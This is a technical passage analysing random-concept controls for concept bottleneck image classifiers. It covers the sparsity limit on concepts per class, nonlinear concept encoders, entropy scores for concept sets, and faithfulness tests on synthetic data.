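In practice, overlap makes the head's task harder. Keep $A = 2z_1 + z_2$ but replace $B$ with the almost identical concept $B' = 2z_1 + 1.01z_2$. The two are still independent, and the head can still compute the probe's score, but only as

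$$z_1 + 2z_2 = 150B' - 149.5A.$$

An error of 0.01 in one score now changes the result by about 1.5, compared with 0.01 for the original concepts, whose weights were 1 and −1. Mathematicians call a set of directions poorly conditioned when it requires such large weights.

Three features of ordinary training then work against the head:

- **Regularisation.** A penalty on the squared weights would charge the new head about 45,000, compared with 2 for the original one. The training procedure will usually accept a worse fit instead. A penalty that sets most weights to zero causes a similar problem, because an exact reconstruction generally combines all the scores, and this is why limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC) hurts random concepts.
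- **Few examples.** CUB has about 59 photographs per species, including the test images, and with 512 concepts the head has 512 weights to fit for each species. When the useful signal is a tiny difference between large scores, a few dozen examples may not be enough to separate it from noise.
- **Limited training time.** Gradient-based training adjusts the head quickly along directions in which the scores vary a lot and slowly along the others. Yan and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 passes through the training images, which gave their head an unusually good chance of using the weak directions.

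The cone alone is a fairly mild problem. In an idealised set of 512 phrases in which every pair has a cosine of 0.51, the concept layer stretches the one shared direction about 23 times as much as the others, but it scales all the others equally. The ellipsoid's uneven shape is probably more harmful. Levi and Gilboa found that a few of the 512 coordinates vary much more than the rest and that many are correlated, so the text vectors vary little in some directions. If the classes differ mainly in those directions, random phrases will do worse than Gaussian directions at the same $K$. They could also do better, because CLIP's training makes text vectors reflect differences between images. We can't tell from the theorem for Gaussian directions which effect is stronger.

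The choice of random words may matter for the same reason. Levi and Gilboa found that CLIP places common concepts closer to the average vector than unusual ones. Everyday words may therefore overlap more than rare words when used as a control, and give lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to relevance. A researcher can check for this by comparing the singular values of the real and random versions of $W_c$, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches different directions. If the random set is much worse conditioned, part of the accuracy gap between real and random concepts may reflect the random set's lack of variety.

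### Why yes-or-no scores also keep information

Reducing each random score to its sign discards the exact value, but a large set of signs still reveals a lot about the activations. Take two activation vectors $u$ and $v$ separated by an angle $\theta$, and a random Gaussian direction $r$. The scores $r\cdot u$ and $r\cdot v$ have different signs only when the plane perpendicular to $r$ passes between the two vectors. All orientations of that plane are equally likely, so

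$$\Pr\left[\operatorname{sign}(r\cdot u) \ne \operatorname{sign}(r\cdot v)\right] = \frac{\theta}{\pi},$$

with $\theta$ in radians. Vectors at 60 degrees disagree on a third of the signs on average, and vectors at 18 degrees on a tenth.

One sign gives very little information about the angle between two images' activations, but the proportion of signs that differ between the images, taken over many random concepts, is a good estimate of it. For an angle of 60 degrees, the standard error is about 8.5 degrees with 100 random concepts and about 4.2 degrees with 400. Images with similar activations therefore receive similar patterns of yes-or-no answers, even though the questions are meaningless.

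A linear head can use these patterns directly. Give each sign the same weight as before, $(r_k\cdot w)/K$. The average result over random draws is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{w\cdot z}{\lVert z\rVert},$$

which is the probe's score without its constant term, multiplied by a number that is the same for every class. With enough concepts, the head would therefore rank the classes as the probe does, apart from the effect of those constants. The signs lose only the length of $z$, but each one is a cruder measurement than a soft score, so hard scores generally need a larger set to reach the same precision. This is consistent with the random hyperplanes of Mahinpei and colleagues, where hard scores were less accurate than soft ones at every set size.

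Yan and colleagues note that CLIP's similarity scores are all positive, so a threshold of zero would mark every concept as present in every image and give the head no way to tell images apart. Setting each concept's threshold at its average score over the training images avoids this. Whether a concept is marked as present then depends on how an image differs from the average image, and random words can again divide the images into groups that a head can learn.

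## Does limiting the concepts used per class make the control informative?

Random concepts do well when the head can combine hundreds of scores, so limiting how many scores each class can use should hurt them more than it hurts real concepts. It usually does, and the gap between real and random concepts can grow from a few points to 20 or more. But the limit applies to each class separately, so the head still chooses from a large set of scores. It also doesn't stop a trained concept layer from putting class information into a single score.

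### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues proposed the limit in the same paper as their theorem on random concept layers. They wanted a measure that would cover two kinds of model. Some models have a short concept list and a dense head, in which every class has a weight for every concept. Others have a long list and a sparse head, in which most weights are zero. The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

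$$\mathrm{NEC}(W_F) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left[(W_F)_{ij}\neq 0\right],$$

where $L$ is the number of classes. A head for three classes with 2, 5 and 8 nonzero weights has an NEC of 5. For a dense head, the NEC is simply $K$.

To make a head sparse, they add an elastic-net penalty to its classification loss:

$$\lambda\left[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W_F\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert W_F\rVert_1\right].$$

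The second term pushes weights to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Training starts with the strongest penalty, which gives the sparsest head, and then weakens the penalty in steps. This produces a series of heads called a regularisation path. Srivastava and colleagues used 50 values of $\lambda$, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with the largest 500 times the smallest. They took the head whose NEC was closest to the target and set its smallest weights to zero until its NEC matched the target exactly.

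They report accuracy at NEC = 5, because a person can easily inspect five concepts. They also report the average accuracy at NEC = 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, which shows how much a model depends on longer explanations.

### VLG-CBM and random directions

The same paper introduced VLG-CBM, in which a language model lists concepts for each class. An object detector, Grounding DINO, then searches each training photograph only for the concepts listed for that photograph's class and draws a box around each match. Discarding low-confidence boxes leaves a yes-or-no label for every concept in every photograph, and a linear concept layer learns to predict these labels. On CUB, the detector found 97% of the concepts that human annotators had marked (recall), and 72% of its detections agreed with their annotations (precision).

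For the control, Srivastava and colleagues left the concept layer at its random starting values and trained only the sparse head. These are the accuracies at NEC = 5 (Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene):

| Backbone | Dataset | Random directions | Random (%) | Label-free CBM (%) | VLG-CBM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
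| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 4,096 | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CUB | 512 | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 4,096 | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Places365 | 2,048 | 17.57 | 37.65 | 41.92 |
| ResNet-18 trained on CUB | CUB | 512 | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

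With the CLIP backbone at NEC = 5, random directions trail VLG-CBM by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and by nearly 42 on ImageNet. Relaxing the limit helps the random model more than VLG-CBM. On CIFAR-10, the random model's average accuracy over the six NEC levels is 77.45%, about 10 points above its accuracy at NEC = 5, while VLG-CBM's average is only 0.08 points higher. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a small NEC controls leakage, so accuracy better reflects the semantic information the concept layer has learned.

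The last row of the table doesn't fit that conclusion. On CUB with a ResNet-18 backbone, random directions beat Label-free CBM by 15 points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM. The normalised gap between VLG-CBM and random directions is 0.09, compared with 0.58 on the same dataset with the CLIP backbone. Random directions also beat Label-free CBM on the six-level average, by 73.44% to 69.11%. Label-free CBM's concepts therefore do worse than random directions on this control, even with about five concepts per species.

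### Five concepts per class are not five concepts

An NEC of 5 limits each class to about five concepts, but different classes can use different ones. With 512 random directions, there are about $2.9\times10^{11}$ possible sets of five, and training uses the class labels to find a good set for each species. If each of the 200 species took five directions at random, the head would use about 440 of the 512. Similarly, De Santis and colleagues found that 253 of the 278 concepts in a CUB model still had a nonzero weight at NEC = 5.

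An idealised calculation shows how much this selection can help. Suppose the 200 species' average scores along each random direction follow a bell curve, and measure them in standard deviations from its centre. A species is typically 0.8 from the centre along an arbitrary direction, but about 2.9 on average along the five of 512 directions where it is furthest out. Adding those five scores, with signs chosen to make them all positive, gives the species a total of about 14. For any other species, the same signed sum is centred near zero with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the total easily identifies the right species. If the five directions were fixed in advance, the total would be only about 4, and several of the other 199 species would typically exceed it.

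Class labels gave the same advantage when they guided the selection of GPT-3 attributes, but the sparse head makes a separate selection for every class. A larger random set gives the head more directions to select from. On CUB, the random set had 512 directions and Label-free CBM has about 210 concepts, so the comparison does not hold $K$ equal. The difference in $K$ probably explains only part of the 15-point difference, since selecting from 210 directions instead of 512 lowers the average distance only from 2.9 to 2.6 units in the idealised calculation. Label-free CBM's concepts may also overlap more than random directions do, which would leave the head fewer distinct scores to choose from.

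Shrinking the concept set is a much stricter limit. LM4CV, the label-guided search by Yan and colleagues, has a dense head, so reaching NEC = 5 means cutting the whole list to five concepts. With the CLIP backbone, Srivastava and colleagues measured LM4CV's accuracy at 53.72% on CIFAR-10 and 3.63% on CUB, well below random directions on both. They attribute this to the dense head, which connects every class to every concept, including irrelevant ones, so a small NEC forces the model to drop most of its concepts. LM4CV has to separate CUB's 200 species using the same five numbers, while the random model has 512 numbers and can use a different five for each species.

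The explanations also get worse. Srivastava and colleagues show that at NEC = 5, LM4CV explains different birds with the same five phrases, and only the phrases' contributions change. One of the phrases compares the tail with that of "other pelican species".

LM4CV's result therefore doesn't show that its concepts are worse than random ones. A fair control would use five random concepts in total. Wang and Paschke tested small sets of random phrases on CIFAR-10, with no sparsity penalty and a different CLIP backbone, ViT-B/32. Accuracy was 31% with two phrases, 42% with four, and 56% or 63% with eight, depending on the experiment. With five, it would probably be around 45 to 50%, slightly below LM4CV's 53.72% and far below the 67.55% for random directions at NEC = 5. On CUB, Yan and colleagues got only 2.42% with four random phrases, about a tenth of the 25.37% for random directions at NEC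 = 5. Most of the random model's accuracy at NEC = 5 must therefore come from being able to use different concepts for different classes.

### A backbone trained on the classes

Random directions did much better on CUB with the ResNet-18 than with the other backbone, most likely because the ResNet-18 had already learned to classify these 200 species. Selection alone can't explain the difference, since both models had 512 directions and the same limit. The ResNet-18 scores 76.70% with its own classifier, so random directions at NEC = 5 keep about 90% of its accuracy.

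Training a network to classify birds pulls photographs of the same species together in activation space and pushes different species apart. A random direction therefore gives similar scores to most photographs of one species. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so its activations may vary more with pose, lighting and background.

The idealised calculation above ignored this variation within a species. If it is a third as large as the variation between species, a photograph's total for its own species is 14, give or take about 0.7, and the highest total for any other species is typically around 6.5, so five well-chosen random directions are still enough. If it is three times as large as the variation between species, the total for the photograph's own species is 14, give or take 6.7, and the highest of the others is around 19. The head would then usually be wrong, even with directions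 selected in the same way.

This explanation is an inference, because the experiment did not include a ResNet-18 trained on something other than birds. The ImageNet results are consistent with it. With 4,096 random directions in both cases, the random model reached 57% of VLG-CBM's accuracy on the backbone trained to classify ImageNet and 30% on CLIP. On Places365, where the ImageNet-trained backbone had not learned the classes, the figure was 42%. The backbones also differ in size and overall quality, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training on the classes. But they suggest that a random control at NEC = 5 is hardest to interpret when the backbone has already been trained on the task, because a few random projections of its activations can then be enough to identify the class.

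### Whether five concepts explain the decision

A small NEC has a separate benefit for explanations. Developers often show users only the concepts that contribute most, even if the head uses many more. To test whether this is a fair summary, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each CUB species and counted how many predictions changed:

| Model | Changed predictions (%) |
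|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, trained for NEC = 5 | 0.12 |
| Label-free CBM | 49.21 |
| LaBo | 81.40 |
| LM4CV | 98.34 |

For the three models without a limit on concepts per class, a list of five concepts leaves out much of what determines the prediction. The test is a good argument against explaining a prediction with only a few of the many concepts used to calculate it, but it doesn't compare the methods well. VLG-CBM already had an average of five weights per species, so pruning removed only the extra weights of species with more than five. A model with random directions and an NEC of 5 would probably pass too, because pruning would remove few of its weights.

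A complete explanation can also be unhelpful. When Srivastava and colleagues set Label-free CBM to NEC = 5, the concepts outside the top five no longer mattered, but some explanations remained poor. For one bird, the largest contribution to the prediction came from the bird not having "a brown and white color scheme".

### Random words in the same pipeline

Besides lacking meaning, the random directions in these tests are untrained, whereas VLG-CBM's concept layer learned from labels that depend on the class. A trained layer can get around any limit on the number of concepts used per class. In the extreme case, the layer has one row per species, copied from a linear probe, and the head passes each row's score to the matching species. The NEC is then 1, and the accuracy equals the probe's, whatever the developer names the rows.

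De Santis and colleagues found that VLG-CBM comes close to this extreme. They replaced its CUB concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", keeping the number of concepts, their assignment to species and the rest of the method unchanged. The word "bird" made the detector more likely to find a match. The random phrases became markers for their assigned species, and with only one or two of them per prediction, the model was nearly as accurate as the original network, which scored 76.67%. The model with real concepts was also nearly as accurate using one or two concepts per prediction.

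VLG-CBM's lead over random directions at NEC = 5 disappears when the random concepts go through the same training. At least on CUB, the lead is therefore not evidence that the meanings of VLG-CBM's concepts matter.

De Santis and colleagues then had the detector search for every concept in every photograph. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts, and real concepts did slightly better when predictions used few concepts. They made the same comparison for their own model, M-CBM, which extracts concepts from the backbone's activations and uses GPT-4.1 to name and label them. M-CBM beat its random-word version at about three to five concepts per prediction, but the two were similar at about ten or more. Limiting the number of concepts can therefore make the control informative, but only if the limit is tight and the concept labels don't depend on the class.

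Their limit was a modified version of NEC called the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For image $i$ and class $r$, the contribution of a concept is the absolute value of its score multiplied by its weight. Let $\kappa_\tau(i,r)$ be the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least a fraction $\tau$ of the total. With $N$ images,

$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\kappa_\tau(i,r).$$

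$\tau$ is set to 0.95, so an NCC of 5 means that, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of a class's total contribution. At $\tau = 1$, NCC equals NEC if no concept score is exactly zero.

De Santis and colleagues introduced NCC because NEC's strictness depends on the number of classes. An NEC of 5 allows up to 5,000 concepts in a model with 1,000 classes but only 15 in a model with three, which may be too few if the images within a class vary a lot. NCC removes this cap for small tasks, but this also loosens the restriction on random concepts. The researchers acknowledge that NCC does not eliminate leakage, since models with random words remain far more accurate than chance.

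### How later papers use the limit

Several later papers use NEC mainly to compare methods more fairly. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) keeps it near 30 for every method, close to the original Label-free CBM's value. This equalises the length of the explanations, but a limit of 30 restricts random concepts much less than a limit of 5. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports accuracy at limits from 5 to 100. Its model activates few concepts per image, so the paper also tests a version of Label-free CBM that keeps only the same number of its highest concept scores. This version does consistently worse than the ordinary one, so sparsity alone does not explain the new model's advantage. This comparison doesn't change the concepts, so it can't test whether their meanings matter.

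Tapli and colleagues argue that comparing relevant and irrelevant concepts should be standard practice. They also say that VLG-CBM and other linear models reduce to a probe. A small NEC weakens the second claim, because each row of $W_F W_c$ must then combine only about five concept rows and can't match an arbitrary probe. *CBM-Bench*, a set of tests for CBMs, includes neither NEC nor random concepts among its metrics.

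Wang and Paschke report NEC alongside a random baseline. In their decision tree, a class relies on the concepts at the branch points along its path, so it can't select freely from the whole set. On CIFAR-10, with 60 concepts and an NEC of about 7, the tree scored 91.59% with real concepts and 76.46% with random phrases, a gap of 15 points. The gap was less than 2 points for LaBo's concepts in an ordinary CBM with an NEC of about 57.

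Part of this gap probably comes from selection, because the method used class labels to choose the real concepts, while the random phrases were drawn without any selection. In a separate test, the tree scored 81.3% with randomly selected real concepts, less than 5 points above its score with random phrases. Selection could therefore account for about two-thirds of the gap, though the settings may have differed slightly between the two tests.

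Their experiments also show that the accuracy of sparse random models can vary a lot. With 60 random phrases on CIFAR-10 and a moderately strong penalty, an ordinary CBM averaged 56% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Results with 1,024 random directions should vary less because each class is more likely to have useful ones available. Srivastava and colleagues gave no error bars for their random baseline because repeating the experiments was too expensive. Small differences from that baseline, such as the 6 points between random directions and Label-free CBM on CUB with CLIP, are therefore hard to interpret.

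## Does a nonlinear concept encoder make the choice of concepts matter?

Tapli and colleagues change the concept layer rather than restricting how many concepts the head can use for each class. They argue that random concepts do well because most recent CBMs are linear from the backbone's activations to the class scores, so they add a nonlinear step. With this step, replacing real concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on one dataset by roughly 25 points. But the step does not block the mechanism that lets random concepts succeed, and much of the drop may occur because the random strings are hard to learn.

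### The linearity problem

Tapli and colleagues call it the "linearity problem" that a linear concept layer followed by a linear head is equivalent to the single matrix $W_F W_c$. They conclude that the concept scores are mathematically redundant and that the model's behaviour does not depend on the concept set. Early CBMs had nonlinear concept predictors, but those in post-hoc CBM, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM are linear.

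The conclusion is too strong as a general rule. In these models the developer fixes $W_c$ before training the head, so the concept set determines which products the head can reach. The choice of concepts stops mattering for accuracy only when the rows of $W_c$ cover the directions that separate the classes. Srivastava and colleagues prove that random Gaussian rows do this once $K$ reaches $d$. Tapli and colleagues compared large sets on ImageNet100, with 4,751 concepts from GPT-3 and 2,500 random strings.

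### Adding a ReLU

Their replacement for the linear concept layer, which they call a concept encoder, has two layers with a ReLU between them. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The predicted concept scores are

$$\hat{c} = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z).$$

The encoder learns to match scores from SAIL, a vision-language model that Zhang, Yang and Agrawal introduced in *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models* (2024). Like CLIP, SAIL maps images and text into a shared space. If $v$ is its vector for an image and $t_k$ its vector for concept $k$, the target is

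$$c_k = \frac{t_k\cdot v - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the training data. Training minimises the mean squared difference between $\hat{c}$ and $c$ without using class labels. A linear head with an elastic-net penalty then learns the classes.

For comparison, Tapli and colleagues removed only the ReLU. They used a ResNet-50 backbone and repeated each experiment ten times from different random starting weights. The linear models were about as accurate with random strings as with GPT-3's concepts on both ImageNet100 and Places365 scenes.

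The nonlinear comparison used the random strings but not the terms from Roman law. On ImageNet100, the nonlinear model's accuracy was roughly 25 points lower with the strings than with real concepts, and on both datasets it varied more from run to run with the strings.

The nonlinear (ReLU) model scored about 85% with GPT-3's concepts, so a 25-point drop with meaningless strings leaves about 60% on a task where chance is 1%. The normalised gap is about 0.3, which means the model keeps around 70% of its advantage over guessing. Part of the gap could also come from set size, since there were nearly twice as many GPT-3 concepts as strings.

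### The cost in accuracy, and distillation

The ReLU lowers accuracy even when the concepts are relevant. To recover some of the lost accuracy, Tapli and colleagues use knowledge distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs. The head learns from both the true class labels and the class scores of a linear probe on the same backbone, so it also learns which wrong classes the probe ranks highly for each image.

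Their ablation on ImageNet100 separates the two changes:

| Concept encoder | Without distillation (%) | With distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96 | 90.37 |
| With ReLU | 82.27 | 85.56 |

In the main experiment, the distilled ReLU model scores 85.47% and the linear probe scores 91.30%, so distillation closes about a third of the gap between the ReLU model and the probe. On Places365 it closes less of the gap, raising accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, compared with 47.33% for the probe. Distillation also helps the linear model, which stays about 5 points ahead of the ReLU model on ImageNet100.

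Distillation trains only the head, so it can't add information to the concept scores, but it can train the head to use more of the information already there, including any that has leaked. Since the probe has no concepts, imitating it doesn't push the head to combine concepts the way a person would. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distilled models still need checking for leakage, and that it is unclear whether these models encode label information outside the stated concepts. This caveat also applies to their main result, because the nonlinear model in the comparison with random strings was the distilled one.

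### Why the ReLU leaves the shortcut open

Several objections to the ReLU follow from the model's design, although Tapli and colleagues did not test them. With the ReLU in place, and leaving out constant terms, the class scores are

$$W_F W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z).$$

There is nothing between the head and the encoder's last layer, and both are linear, so $W_F W_2$ is again a single matrix. If that made the concept scores redundant in a linear CBM, it makes them redundant here. The classifier as a whole is now a small neural network instead of a linear probe, but it can still be accurate whatever its concepts are called. (The paper's abstract puts the nonlinear layer between the concept scores and the classifier, but the model in the experiments has it inside the encoder.)

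The head could still unmix scrambled concepts, as it can in a linear CBM. If a rotation matrix $M$ mixes every concept's target with every other's, an encoder whose last layer is $M W_2$ fits the mixed targets exactly as well as $W_2$ fits the originals, because a rotation doesn't change the total squared error. The head then only has to undo the rotation. A ReLU inside the encoder can't make that harder, though a sparsity penalty can.

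Nor does a ReLU stop an encoder from behaving linearly. For any number $a$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a) = a,$$

so two hidden units can pass on one number unchanged. An encoder with enough hidden units could copy the linear encoder exactly, along with its accuracy of over 85% on random strings. If the hidden layer was wide enough, the drop must have come from what the encoder learned in training.

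Suppose an encoder matched SAIL's scores perfectly. Each target is a linear function of $v$ plus a constant, and Zhang and colleagues give SAIL's image vectors 1,024 dimensions. The 2,500 strings supply more than twice that many scores. Unless the strings' text vectors miss some directions, a linear head could recover $v$ from the scores, just as it can recover activations from random projections, and use it to classify the image. SAIL's vectors achieve 73.4% zero-shot accuracy on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and a head trained on labelled photographs of only 100 classes should do considerably better. With a perfect encoder, a classifier using random strings would therefore probably be highly accurate. The low accuracy that Tapli and colleagues observed suggests that their encoder was far from perfect.

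Experiments with other nonlinear predictors also give reason to doubt that a nonlinear encoder makes the choice of concepts matter. Lockhart and colleagues used neural networks to predict concepts and still found leakage through soft scores. Park attributes Label-free CBM's high accuracy with shuffled labels to its continuous concept scores, and an encoder with an internal ReLU also produces continuous scores.

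### Meaning or difficulty

The drop might therefore occur because the strings' scores are hard to predict. "A keypad on one side" describes something visible, so a network that recognises objects probably has activations that help predict SAIL's score for that phrase. SAIL's score for "ukwnyhilecetox" may depend on faint image features that the ResNet-50 barely represents.

A linear encoder would also fit such targets poorly, but its scores would still be a linear projection of the activations, so the head could correct much of the error. A nonlinear encoder that fits poorly can distort or discard information in ways that a linear head can't reverse. This would explain why the same strings hurt one model and not the other.

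The larger spread between runs fits this explanation. Unstable training could make some runs do better than others, but the strings' lack of meaning can't explain the difference because they were equally meaningless in every run.

The relevance of the concepts may still contribute. SAIL's scores for GPT-3's concepts probably vary mostly with the objects in the picture, so an encoder trained to predict them would learn features that separate the classes. Random strings are less useful for this. But this would only affect what the encoder learns, and wouldn't show that the scores track the concepts they are named after.

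One way to separate the two explanations would be to train a head directly on SAIL's scores for the strings, without the concept encoder. If that head were accurate, the encoder must be losing the information. Another would be to train the encoder, with the sparsity penalty switched off, on the rotated targets described above, which are as easy to fit as the real concepts but have no names. If accuracy did not fall, missing names alone could not explain a drop with random strings.

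Reporting how well the encoder fits each set would also help. Label-free CBM already checks this when it filters out poorly matched concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues set the filter's cut-off at 0.45, on a similarity measure that runs from −1 to 1. Applying the same check to the random strings would show how many the encoder had learned at all.

### Scoring a concept set before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a measure, the goodness of concepts, for judging a concept set before training a classifier. It doesn't involve the head, so a head that adapts to a poor set can't make the set look better than it is. They assume that a good explanation is sparse. In a relevant set, a few concepts should fit an image much better than the rest, while irrelevant concepts should all fit about equally badly.

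The calculation starts from the standardised scores $c_{ij}$, for image $i$ and concept $j$. A softmax turns the scores for each image into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the entropy $H_i$ measures how evenly they are spread:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{c_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{c_{il}}}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}.$$

With four concepts, equal scores give an entropy of $\ln 4$, or 1.39, while scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.53. The result for a concept set is the average entropy over all images, and lower is better. A second version first averages the scores within each class, to check whether the concepts are selective for classes as well as for individual images.

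The largest possible entropy is the logarithm of the number of concepts, so a longer list would tend to look worse. Tapli and colleagues therefore keep only the 100 highest-scoring concepts for each image, so the maximum is $\ln 100$, or 4.605. On ImageNet100, with SAIL, the GPT-3 concepts have an entropy of 3.660, the Roman law terms 4.504 and the random strings 4.565. These are the entropies of about 39, 90 and 96 equally weighted concepts. The order is the same with a cut-off of 10 or 250 concepts, and in the class-level version, where the values are 3.738, 4.545 and 4.579.

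The separation is much weaker with other vision-language models. These are the results on ImageNet100, alongside the accuracy of the ResNet-50 classifier trained on each model's scores for the GPT-3 concepts:

| Vision-language model | Entropy, GPT-3 concepts | Entropy, Roman law | Entropy, random strings | Accuracy, GPT-3 concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.660 | 4.504 | 4.565 | 85.56 |
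| CLIP | 4.479 | 4.480 | 4.555 | 89.16 |
| FLAIR | 4.545 | 4.511 | 4.565 | 87.00 |
| SigLIP | 4.494 | 4.534 | 4.522 | 90.12 |

With CLIP, GPT-3's concepts and the Roman law terms are nearly tied, and with FLAIR the Roman law terms do better. Across four models and three datasets, Roman law has lower entropy than the relevant concepts in four of the twelve combinations. Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as clear and consistent, which is true of SAIL but not of CLIP or FLAIR. SAIL also has the lowest accuracy in the table, despite having by far the lowest entropy for relevant concepts. Tapli and colleagues warn that no single threshold works for every vision-language model, so the score can at most be used to compare concept sets within one model.

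The cut-off doesn't fully remove the effect of set size either. CUB's relevant set has 370 concepts, and the random set has 2,500 strings. If the standardised scores were normally distributed noise, the 100 highest would have an entropy of about 4.42 in the relevant set and 4.51 in the random set, because the top scores in a larger set lie closer together. With CLIP, the two sets' entropies on CUB differ by 0.09, about as much as noise alone would produce. With SAIL, they differ by 0.25, so set size would account for roughly a third of the difference.

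Low entropy also does not indicate whether the high scores are correct. A "clouds" score that actually tracks sky may be just as selective as one that tracks clouds.

In a preliminary experiment, Tapli and colleagues used the entropy to filter a set of 75% CUB attributes and 25% random words. They repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. According to the paper, 17.9% of the removed concepts were random words, compared with 13.7% when concepts were removed at random. But random removal should hit random words about 25% of the time, so these figures are more likely the percentages of all the random words that each procedure removed. Either way, removal by entropy hit random words only about 1.3 times as often as random removal did.

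## When does the control misjudge how faithful an explanation is?

A random-concept control tests whether a classifier's accuracy is evidence that the meanings of its concepts matter. It does not test whether a particular explanation is true, so using it to judge faithfulness can lead to two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the classifier is about as accurate with random concepts as with real ones, even though the real concept scores are correct. A miss occurs when the accuracy gap is large but the scores do not track the concepts they name.

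### False alarms

The control is likely to raise a false alarm when random concepts alone nearly match the linear probe's accuracy, because real concepts then have little room to do better. Large sets of random concepts often come this close.

Faithful concepts can even give lower accuracy than random ones if they leave out much of what distinguishes the classes. On CUB, the human annotations of each photograph gave only 37.5% accuracy in the tests by Saralajew and colleagues, while Yan and colleagues got 64.79% from 512 random phrases. A model whose scores reproduced those annotations exactly, and only those, would therefore score about 27 points lower than the random phrases. Better annotations would narrow the difference, since only one crowd worker labelled each photograph. But a model with an incomplete list of concepts can raise its accuracy by leaking, and removing the leak would lower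 its accuracy relative to random words, so a leaky model can do better on the control than a faithful one.

### A dataset with known concepts

False alarms are hard to tell from justified warnings when the images are photographs, because nobody knows for certain which concepts each photograph contains. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore used Elements, a synthetic dataset introduced in *Explaining Explainability*. Its images contain simple objects with a chosen colour, shape and texture, such as a red striped square, while their size, brightness and position vary. Each combination of colour, shape and texture is a separate class. A network can classify the objects accurately only if its activations distinguish all three properties, so the activations of an accurate network contain the information needed for correct concept scores.

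Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a backbone on images with several objects, froze it, and then built concept-based classifiers for images with a single object. With 36 classes, guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.03. The classifiers used the same concepts but learned them from different images or labels. The researchers tested each classifier with a trained head, which can adapt to wrong scores, and with an oracle head, which can't adapt because it applies a fixed rule.

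| How the model learned its concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, images from the task itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Post-hoc CBM, several objects that all have the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Post-hoc CBM, several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Post-hoc CBM, abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
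| Label-free CBM, true labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Label-free CBM, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Label-free CBM, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| VLG-CBM, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained heads are all nearly perfect, while the oracle heads range from perfect to barely better than guessing. A control with random directions could not distinguish these models, because it subtracts the accuracy of random concepts from the trained head's accuracy. The trained heads differ by only about 0.01, so all eight models would have almost the same gap. A small gap would wrongly suggest leakage in the model with the perfect oracle head, and a large gap would hide leakage in the model whose oracle head barely beats guessing. In the same paper's size sweep, trained concept layers only slightly outperformed random directions.

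A model can also have high concept accuracy but a low oracle-head score. VLG-CBM got 85% of the concept values right, yet its oracle head scored 0.04. An image of one object has only three of the concepts, so a model can be right about most concepts by marking nearly all of them absent. For example, if the 36 classes came from four colours, three shapes and three textures, marking all ten concepts absent would be 70% accurate but give the oracle head no information for telling the classes apart.

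The opposite happened in the second row, where concept accuracy was only 0.70 but the oracle head scored 0.99. The learned concept directions nearly matched those learned from the task's own labels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. The model had probably learned the right directions but the wrong cut-offs, because an image full of red objects gives a stronger "red" score than an image with one. The yes-or-no answers were often wrong, but the correct colour could still have the highest score.

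An oracle head also requires the correct rule from concepts to classes, which is rarely known outside synthetic data. Park's test avoids this requirement by putting true concept values into the trained head, but it still needs true concept labels.

### Learning concepts from different images

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two causes of unfaithful scores. One is covariate shift, where the images used to learn a concept differ from those in the task, although the concept means the same thing in both. For instance, a post-hoc CBM might learn "striped" from pictures of fabric and then have to recognise stripes on birds.

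In the Elements experiment, the model that learned from abstract patterns was 98% accurate on new images of that kind but 77% accurate on the task. A developer who tested the concepts only on held-out concept images would have seen little wrong. Class accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because the trained head compensated for it.

A result from domain adaptation theory shows that the concept error on the task images is at most the error on the concept images, plus a term for the difference between the two sets of images, plus the error of the best single rule for both sets. The last term should be small if the concept means the same thing in both sets and the concept layer can represent it.

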